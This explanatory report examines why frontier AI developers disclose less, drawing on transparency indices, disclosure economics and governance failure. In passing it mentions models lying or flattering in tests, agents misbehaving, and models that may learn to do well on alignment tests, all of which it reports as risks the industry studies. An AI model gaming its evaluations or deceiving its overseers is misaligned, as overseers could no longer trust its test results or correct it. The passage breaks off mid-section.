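# Why frontier AI developers disclose less: competition, weak governance and the case for mandatory transparency

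## What would count as a market failure or a governance failure in AI disclosure?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer collects data, such as text from the internet, and spends weeks or months of computing time adjusting the weights until the model can predict that data well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Staff test it for useful and dangerous abilities, and the company then sells access to it, uses it in-house, or both. Outsiders can try the finished product, but they have to rely on the company for nearly everything they know about how it was made and tested.

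Transparency means the release of significant information about a company's models and practices. The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a Stanford-led team scores AI companies each year on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. One explanation is a market failure, in which firms acting in their own interest at market prices produce too little of something society values, in this case information. Another is a governance failure, in which the boards, industry bodies or governments that could require disclosure do not require it or do not enforce the requirement. Some of the missing information may also be better left unpublished, in which case withholding it is not a failure.

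### What a developer could disclose, and to whom

The index is organized along the supply chain, from the resources that go into a model to its effects after release. Dividing information into five kinds is more useful for explaining why a company doesn't disclose something, because the reasons differ by kind.

- Inputs: the data, computing power and money behind a model. Wan and colleagues ask, for instance, for the top five sources for each way a company acquires data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, written as a power of ten such as 10^26.
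- Model properties: size, design, the kinds of material the model can handle, and its relation to other models, for example whether it is a smaller version of an existing one.
- Capability and risk tests: what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon, and how well its safeguards hold up under attack.
- Incidents: failures, security breaches and harms, whether they happen inside the company or among its users.
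- Use: who uses the model and for what. This includes internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release.

Internal deployment is the least familiar of these. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's model-training systems. They want developers to report how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Through this work, a flawed model could pass its flaw on to its successors, and no customer could notice.

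Companies treat the five kinds very differently. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model it released in September 2026, in three sentences that name no dataset and give no quantities. It gives far more detail about its tests, reporting that it gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics to check for even-handedness and ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for lying, flattery and similar behavior. It also discloses that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behavior from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity testing. Whether Anthropic is transparent therefore depends on which kind of information a reader cares about.

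What counts as a failure also depends on who receives the information: the public, customers, investors, regulators, auditors or rivals. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including rivals. In confidential reporting, a developer gives information to a regulator or auditor, and nobody publishes it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, leans towards public disclosure. It reasons that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and that governments have limited resources. The argument is strong for the sources of training data, since a list that only a regulator can see doesn't help a photographer find out whether a company trained on her pictures.

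The case for public disclosure is weaker for a working method of defeating a model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that such details go first to those who can fix the problem. Customers need the broad test results, since a business that builds a product on a model has to decide which safeguards to add. Investors need information about costs, legal exposure and serious incidents, and they seem poorly informed at present. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings of the kind US-listed companies use to announce major events, and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive.

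Some facts are useful mainly to a regulator, such as the share of a developer's computing power that goes to internal use. A sharp rise in that share suggests that the company is automating its own research, and Charnock and colleagues point out that publishing the figure could push rivals to speed up in response. They would give the public a summary and send the sensitive detail to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. An auditor can check the company's account against its internal records, which neither public nor confidential reports do on their own.

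### System cards, safety frameworks and open weights

Developers now publish most of their information about risk in system cards and model cards. A system card describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and is usually published at release; a model card is a shorter version. Even a long system card can leave readers unable to check its claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

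A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most frameworks, unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power, set no explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers are also free to rewrite their frameworks. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, and Anthropic has since issued another.

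Openness, the public release of a model's weights, differs from transparency. It lets anyone download, run and study the model, but the weights do not come with a list of the training data or a record of incidents during development. An open developer can therefore still be secretive. Wan and colleagues gave IBM and AI21 Labs an average transparency score of 81, but gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three open developers with more influence, an average of 30. A closed developer can also publish a good deal. Openness may also make it harder to disclose how a model is used, since a developer cannot easily follow a model that other people run on their own machines.

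### Three ways a market can produce too little information

In economics, a market failure occurs when free exchange allocates resources inefficiently. Three of the common causes listed in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its analysts (EPA 2024) are relevant to AI disclosure.

The first is information asymmetry, in which the seller knows much more about a product than buyers or the public. The standard account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. To apply it to AI, suppose that customers would pay $100 a month for a thoroughly tested model and $60 for a carelessly tested one, that the two are equally common, and that no outsider can tell them apart. Customers will then offer about $80. If a thoroughly tested model costs $90 to supply, the careful developer loses money and either cuts the testing or leaves the market. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It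 Into A Market* (2026) describes this mechanism in current AI markets, where suppliers can highlight the benchmarks on which they do well and under-report limitations and safety risks. A classic reply, known as unraveling, is that under ideal conditions firms disclose voluntarily because buyers read silence as bad news.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats information asymmetries and market failures as separate categories, while the EPA and most economists count information asymmetry as one cause of market failure. The economists' usage is more helpful for asking why a company would withhold information.

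An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The EPA's example is a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbors. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual imagery made of a real person without their consent. The victim bears the harm but has no part in the transaction between the developer and the user. A developer that does not pay for such harm has little reason to measure it and even less reason to publish the results.

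In its guidelines, the EPA stresses that an externality does not by itself justify regulation. Following the economist Ronald Coase, it explains that the parties can sometimes bargain their way to a good outcome if rights are clear, the damage is known and negotiating takes little time or money. For example, homeowners can negotiate with the one farm whose pesticide reaches their wells. But the future victims of a model's misuse do not know who they are, and secrecy removes one of the conditions for private bargaining by keeping them from seeing what the developer knows. Secrecy also undermines consent. The EPA does not count a risk as an externality if someone knowingly accepts it in exchange for something else, as a worker does by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. A customer who never heard about a model's failures has not accepted the risk in that sense.

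Information can also be a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Bommasani and colleagues note that an attack which defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others. A developer that finds such an attack and publishes a fix therefore helps its competitors at its own expense. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that companies do too little safety research because the costs are large and come early, while much of the benefit goes to others. Wan and colleagues call transparency about AI companies an essential public good, and on many of the subjects where companies disclose least, they do not expect market forces to bring improvement.

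### Governance failure in the firm, the industry and the state

Someone could still make companies disclose, and at three levels there are people with some power to do it.

Inside the firm, the board of directors could require managers to publish test results before each release, or refuse to approve a launch without them. Directors may lack information themselves. Charnock and colleagues list board members among the people whom better reporting on internal deployment would reassure. But directors who keep a profitable secret may be doing what shareholders want. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the board is also supposed to consider the interests of outsiders.

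At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve had done so by the time of its count. The text of the promise, reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has a wide exception. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, and each company judges this for itself. In *The two orders of governance failure*, Howlett and Ramesh warn against assuming that such cooperative arrangements work better than government. They found little evidence for that belief, and argue that networks also fail, for different reasons.

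The state can fail by passing no law, by passing one that leaves the important part unspecified, or by not enforcing the laws it has passed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, may be an example of the second kind of failure. It requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what information about internal deployments those summaries must contain. Speed is part of the difficulty because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years.

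A government failure, by contrast, is a state intervention that leaves matters worse than the market outcome it was meant to correct. A disclosure law could do this by imposing paperwork costs that a giant company would hardly notice but a start-up could not afford, or by making developers publish details that help attackers. Critics of regulation usually have this danger in mind. If a legislature does nothing while disclosure falls, that may be a governance failure instead.

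### Why the diagnosis matters

The EPA has its analysts identify the failure before they choose a policy, because the failure often suggests the remedy. If customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, audits and certificates help because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, they are costly to fake. The same work argues that where harm to outsiders is large and the information asymmetry is deep, disclosure alone will not restore a company's incentive to prevent the harm, and liability rules are needed. If safety information is a public good, governments can pay for it or require every developer to contribute. People who agree on the failure may still disagree about the remedy. The sociologist Bob Jessop notes that neoclassical economists respond to market failure by extending the market, while welfare economists favor state intervention.

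A governance failure requires different remedies, such as directors with more authority, inspectors with enough staff, or penalties large enough to deter violations. Adding a second disclosure law achieves little if nobody enforces the first. A conscientious board, however, can do little about a market failure on its own. If its company publishes and rivals do not, that company alone bears the proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when rivals use what it discloses. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of that disadvantage.

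The two diagnoses are compatible, since competition may give companies a reason to withhold information and missing rules may allow them to do so. But any market failure that a government could have corrected and did not can also be called a governance failure, so the two causes need separate tests. Competition is a cause to the extent that companies would disclose more if competition eased and the rules stayed the same. Weak governance is a cause to the extent that they would disclose more under stronger boards, commitments or laws if competition stayed the same. Both could be true of training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about it, including intellectual property and security, but adds that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

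The view that nothing has failed rests mainly on those legitimate reasons. Secrecy is efficient when publication would do society more harm than good, as it clearly would with instructions for getting past a safeguard against biological weapons. Trade secrets are harder to judge. When a rival copies a training method, the first company's loss is partly the rival's gain, and society loses mainly if companies stop investing in methods they cannot protect. Embarrassment to the developer should not count at all. Charnock and colleagues list, among developers' worries, that reports of highly autonomous internal models could attract scrutiny from regulators, but the prospect of that scrutiny gives everyone else a reason to want the reports.

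Bommasani and colleagues doubt that transparency conflicts with other values as sharply as companies suggest. They strongly believe, but have not measured, that the industry is so immature that it could disclose more with little or no loss of security or competitive position. This is most plausible for facts that rivals already know, and least plausible for details of how a company selects and prepares its data, from which a competitor might learn a lot. Even there, the risk of helping a rival is seldom a good reason to withhold information from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

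## Have AI developers become less transparent, and about what?

Most claims that AI developers have become more secretive are based on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people adapt to many uses.) The index has come out three times, with average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Most of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in which companies the index covers and how they report. But frontier developers did score lower, and some withheld kinds of information they had once published.

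### How the index works

Each of the 100 questions has a written standard for what counts as a yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One is whether the developer measures and discloses how much the training data overlaps with the tests of the model's abilities, since a high score means little if the model was trained on the test questions. All questions carry equal weight, so a company gets the same credit for naming its cloud provider as for disclosing its training compute.

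Wan and colleagues score each company on its flagship model. For 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to fill in a report on their own practices: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the report from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers then scored every item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

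Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. After these responses, final scores were almost ten points higher than the drafts on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that contests its draft scores can therefore outscore an equally transparent one that doesn't.

The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks IBM first with 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney last with 14 each. Mistral's score fell the most since 2024 (37 points), followed by Meta's (29) and OpenAI's (14). The 2025 edition was still the latest on the site in early December 2026. It scores models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have released several generations of models since.

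### How much of the fall is real?

Between 2024 and 2025, the team rewrote most of the questions, scored a different set of companies and received fewer reports from them. Any of these changes could lower the average score even if no company withheld anything new.

Most of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition left the index, and their mean 2024 score, calculated from the published averages, was above 60. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of five or six points, compared with 17 in the headline figures.

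Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2024 every company wrote its own, but in 2025 researchers wrote the reports for companies that declined to take part. Those reports averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the company-written ones. The companies that declined may be more secretive, but Wan and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that companies writing their own reports reveal facts no outsider could have found. For the seven companies that wrote their own report in both years, the average fell by less than two points.

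The average fall is small partly because IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, and neither trains frontier models. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic fell by 5 points, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29, an average of 13.5.

Harder questions could easily account for the falls of five or six points at Anthropic and Google, but Meta's 29-point fall is much harder to explain that way. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with a stricter standard. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for late in development. Some questions became easier, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. IBM and Writer faced the same new questions and still improved, so the revision didn't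 make a lower score inevitable.

Whether developers have become less transparent also depends on the starting year. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the 2023 edition, but companies wrote reports for it, and each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2024 scores were therefore unusually high, partly because companies had been asked for the information. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Of those six, only Meta and OpenAI, the top scorers in 2023, scored lower in 2025 than in 2023. Google gained one point and Anthropic gained ten.

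Some companies have withheld facts about newer models that they had published about earlier ones. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted 2 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, nor the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

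Meta's technical report for Llama 2 described which kinds of behavior the company restricted, but Meta published no such report for Llama 4. It still named the type of chip it used, but no longer said how many. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules, but wrote far less about this for o3. OpenAI also stopped naming its cloud provider, though this hardly matters because it had previously named Microsoft Azure. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate regressions, so the examples can't show whether companies withdrew more information than they added.

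Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, counted both losses and gains in disclosure. They applied 24 of the 2025 questions, all about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), unchanged to 41 downloadable models or groups of models, and compared each release with the one before it in the same family. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across these comparisons, they counted 38 individual losses and 28 gains.

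DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over several releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama and the share of each, but it never gave an equivalent breakdown again.

This comparison is easier to interpret than the index because the questions stay fixed, but the result is modest. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about one time in three. The method may also overstate losses, because a new release gets no credit for earlier documentation unless the developer states that it still applies. The sample also excludes Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models, which are not downloadable.

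OpenAI's biggest cut in disclosure seems to have come before the index existed. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the company described GPT-3 in a long research paper but withheld GPT-4's design and training compute from its technical report. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, seven months before the index's first edition. For later models, readers have to piece the information together from system cards, launch posts and product pages.

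### The subjects on which companies disclose least

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. The table shows the share of available points that companies earned on selected subjects in 2025.

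| Subject | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and makeup of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute, energy and emissions | 26% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Users and effects on society | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 8% |
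| Risks and risk tests | 32% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Rules for users | 69% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

On some subjects, the averages overstate how much most companies disclose. IBM and Writer earned every point on compute, while the other 11 companies averaged 12%. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Anthropic did comparatively well on use because it has published analyses of how people use Claude, including one based on a million conversations.

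Companies also more readily publish their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

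Open-weight models usually come without a full account of their training data. Of the 27 entries that Islam and Zaman class as open-weight, 23 included the size of the training data, but only one included an adequate list of the public datasets in it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Some smaller projects do publish enough for others to rebuild their data.

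### Training compute

Training compute is a single number that developers already have. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies need the figure for regulatory reporting and could publish it the same day. Hardly any do. Most public figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the notable models have none. In a timeline of leading models, Ritchie found no figures directly from developers and almost no estimates for the past year. Anthropic made a partial exception in early December 2026, when it stated that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

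An error of that size makes an estimate nearly useless for some purposes. If the best guess for a model is 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. An outsider comparing two such models could miss a tenfold increase or infer one that didn't happen.

Even partial disclosure makes it much easier to estimate how much computation went into training a model. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of H100 chip time. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that speed. Multiplying the total chip time in seconds by this reduced speed gives about 10^25 operations. Unless the 40% figure is badly wrong, the estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two.

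The figure matters because AI models improve for two reasons: developers use more computing power, and they find better methods. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) explain in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that more computing power requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build, so progress that depends on them could slow down. Better methods need none of these things, and if they account for most of the progress, governments may have little time to react. People outside the companies can't tell which contributes more without knowing how much compute went into each model. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most opaque about the models that probably used the most compute.

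A developer that publishes a number would still need to say what it covers. The index has separate questions for the final training run and for all the work that went into a model, including experiments, and the two can differ greatly. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. A developer could truthfully report the figure for the final run and leave readers with a poor idea of the total.

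### Late and missing model cards

Timing is a separate problem, because a safety document published after a customer has decided to adopt a model can't inform that decision. In the best-known case, Gemini 2.5, Google published the model card and technical report only after a significant delay, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI. For Llama 4, Meta published a model card with figures for chip hours and emissions, but omitted the longer technical report that would have explained how it built the model.

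Missing model cards seem to be a smaller problem now. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website for comparing these documents, covers 28 models released between April 2025 and September 2026 by nine developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. But the site collects published cards, so it doesn't show which models were released without one or how many cards were late.

Publishing a model card also doesn't guarantee that it contains much information. Wan and colleagues found that many cards and technical reports lacked basic facts such as the model's size and design. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero on those questions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections in downloadable models' cards often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content.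 These sections don't explain how the developer tested the model, which failures came up or what kind of attack breaks the safeguards. The number of safety terms in a card depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is. Meta and Google use many and Alibaba's Qwen team uses few, which suggests that developers follow their own habits more than a common standard.

### What developers publish in 2026 that they did not publish before

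Disclosure about risk is the strongest evidence against a general decline in transparency. According to Islam and Zaman's summary, a 2024 study by Xu and Mustafaraj found that OpenAI's documentation had become clearer about limitations and uses but more opaque about development. System cards have since become long. Free Systems puts the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

Much of the new material is about how models behave when they act on their own, including inside the company that made them. One example is Anthropic's use of simulated sessions to look for lying and flattery. Anthropic also publishes risk reports separately from its system cards. Charnock and colleagues cite one from February 2026 and an April update on the alignment risks of Claude Mythos Preview. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites another from August, which Anthropic released in redacted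 form. OpenAI began to publish accounts of its agents' misbehavior.

In September 2026 Anthropic went further by publishing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents and step in, and how it divides its computing power. A year earlier it had earned none of the nine points for compute, one of which is for disclosing how a developer allocates compute between teams. Outsiders now know something about that allocation, but the breakdown doesn't show how much compute it took to train a particular model.

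These figures are hard to compare between companies. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026), an AFP report from 8 December, says both companies revealed data on the pace of their models for the first time. But they disagree about the unit of measurement and when a developer should slow down. No common standard obliges either company to keep reporting its chosen measure if the results become unfavourable.

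Longer risk reports are also not necessarily better evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. They publish results from tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but a model may have learned during training to do well on such tests. To judge whether it has, a reader would need to know how the company trained the model, which is still what frontier developers disclose least about.

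## Why would competition make a developer stay silent?

Competition could instead push a developer to disclose. A developer with good safety results wants customers to see them, and customers may then wonder why its competitors show nothing. Under ideal conditions, this pressure leads companies to disclose nearly all the information they have. Anyone who blames competition for secrecy therefore has to explain which of those conditions fail in AI.

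### From lemons to full disclosure

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can disappear if sellers have no way to prove the quality of their goods. In one example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then refuse to sell. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys one.

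Akerlof's explanation also applies to milder cases such as AI models, which customers are still buying. When buyers judge every seller by the average, a seller that offers good quality shares most of the reward with the whole group. A developer that doubles its safety testing slightly improves customers' opinion of AI models in general, and its rivals benefit almost as much as it does.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, considered sellers who can prove their claims and reached nearly the opposite result, the unraveling mentioned earlier. To apply it to AI, suppose each developer knows how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. The developer can publish proof for free, and customers pay whatever they expect the model to be worth.

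If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer is average and pay 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then does better by publishing. Once they have, customers conclude that a silent developer must be between 0 and 0.5, and they pay only 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now publish too, and the price of a silent developer's model falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that no other outcome is stable, because the best firm in any silent group is worth more than the group's average and so gains by publishing.

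The result depends on several assumptions. Developers must know the quality of their models, and customers must know that developers know it. Publishing must cost nothing, and customers must be able to trust what a developer publishes. Customers must also notice when a developer stays silent and draw the right conclusion. The developer must care only about what those customers will pay.

The assumption that developers know their results can easily be wrong. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some firms have no information, firms with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that half of all developers have never run a particular safety test and can't prove that they haven't. Their models are average on the whole, so customers can't assume the worst about a silent developer. Smith's formula then implies that developers who ran the test and scored below about 0.41 will say nothing. Even if only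 a fifth of developers have skipped the test, the cutoff is still about 0.31. Requiring developers to say whether they had run the test would help, even if they could keep the result private, because customers could again treat silence about a known result as a bad sign.

### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia extended the theory to include proprietary cost, the harm to a firm when rivals use what it publishes. This cost makes silence ambiguous, as Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*. A silent firm may have bad news, or good news that isn't good enough to outweigh that harm.

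Suppose quality still ranges evenly from 0 to 1, but publishing costs c. A developer of quality x gets x − c if it publishes. If every developer below some cutoff T stays silent, customers value a silent developer at that group's average quality, T/2. A developer at the cutoff gets the same from publishing as from staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.1, the fifth of developers with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and customers pay 0.1 for a silent developer's model. A developer at 0.15 stays silent because it would keep only 0.05 after publishing, while one at 0.3 publishes because it would keep 0.2. If c is 0.25, half of developers stay silent. If c is 0.5, they all do, because even the best developer would keep only 0.5 after publishing, the same amount customers pay for a silent developer's model. Fairly small costs can have large effects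 because each developer that joins the silent group raises the group's average quality, which makes silence less damaging for the next developer.

Zhu adds that the proprietary cost may fall over time, which would lower the cutoff and give firms a reason to delay. For example, a developer might publish a technique a year after launch, once rivals have found it themselves. But late publication doesn't prove that there was a proprietary cost, because a company with bad results might also wait in the hope that better ones will offset them.

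In Smith's model, disclosure raises the price customers pay strong developers and lowers the price they pay weak ones, so it doesn't raise the average price. When c is 0.1, four-fifths of developers publish, so publishing costs the average developer 0.08 and earns it nothing. Smith concludes that developers would all be better off if they could agree, before knowing their results, to publish nothing. An industry body that sets its own disclosure rules may therefore require little disclosure, even if its strongest members later want to publish. Society loses less than the developers do, because rivals can use what they learn.

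According to Smith, critics often object that the model assumes disclosure costs a firm the same whatever it reveals. In practice, the cost depends largely on how rivals respond to good news. If a company reveals that it has a secure cost advantage, rivals may retreat, and unraveling works again. If it reveals strong demand for a product they all sell, rivals may expand, so the firms with the best news have the most to lose. Alfred Wagenhofer found in 1990 that some firms in this position disclose results only when they are moderately good.

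Customers can infer that the silent developers are the worst ones if the cost of disclosure is fixed, but if it rises with quality, some of the leaders may be silent too. The cost also depends on the kind of information. A rival can copy a method of preparing training data, but it gains little from a count of customer complaints. If proprietary cost were the whole explanation, developers would hide their methods and publish their complaint counts.

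### Do buyers punish silence?

Salad dressing provides some evidence of whether buyers assume the worst about silent sellers. US food companies could choose whether to print a nutrition label on most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made it compulsory. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label, as the theory predicts for the best products, but most of the fattier ones did not.

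But the unraveling stopped partway. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost significant sales once they had to carry a label, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about them. A high proprietary cost is an unlikely explanation, since Mathios describes labeling as credible and cheap. It seems more likely that many shoppers didn't think about the missing label at all. Missing information about AI is probably even harder to notice, because fat content is a single number in a standard format, while a developer can choose among hundreds of test results and publish the flattering ones.

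Dranove and Jin also treat incomplete unraveling as a central question in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. They ask why sellers fail to disclose voluntarily and whether governments should then require them to.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how buyers behave in a simulated AI market. The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in a photograph, approving a loan, and detecting a fake hotel review. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. Each correct answer paid 30 coins, or about ten cents. The systems were replaced after every decision so that participants couldn't find a good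 one and keep using it.

Six groups of 50 people differed in how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and in whether participants saw an accuracy label. The label was truthful but incomplete. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, whose weakness was in their training data. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

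The accuracy label helped people choose better systems, but it didn't make them use AI more often. With three lemons, the label raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions, or about one more correct answer. The gain was 24 coins with six lemons and 8 with nine, the last too small to distinguish from chance. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems is good. Choosing only among those four would still raise the chance of getting a good system from 10% to 25%, nearly as large a gain as with three lemons (from 70% to 88%). But participants used the label less effectively as lemons became more common. Erlei and colleagues suggest that more capable participants may have stopped using AI when lemons were common, or that the labels took more effort to interpret. Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, or about three more correct answers. A developer's benchmark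 scores may likewise be accurate but of little use to customers if many weak models also score well.

Participants who had an accuracy label or no information became more cautious as lemons became more common, but not cautious enough. They handed 60% of decisions to an AI when three systems in ten were lemons, and 33% when nine were, although doing so then lost them money on average. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare, underestimated it when lemons were common, and learned little over the 30 rounds. If real customers behave this way, a developer loses less by staying silent than the theory of unraveling assumes.

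Even with full disclosure, participants who could identify the good system with certainty used it for only 58% of decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have.

The experiment studied only buyers. The researchers fixed the prices and quality of the systems, so no seller had to decide whether to disclose or whether to leave the market. The lemons were also unusually bad, given that a coin toss would be right half the time on these yes-or-no questions. Large companies that test models before buying them might do better than the participants. Still, the results suggest that ordinary users can't be relied on to force disclosure by avoiding silent developers.

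### Benefits that go to outsiders and rivals

Even perfectly attentive customers would care little about some of the information a developer could disclose. For example, hospitals and banks can strengthen their defenses if a developer reports that its model can help people break into computer networks. But many of them buy nothing from that developer, and the report may alarm some of its customers into leaving.

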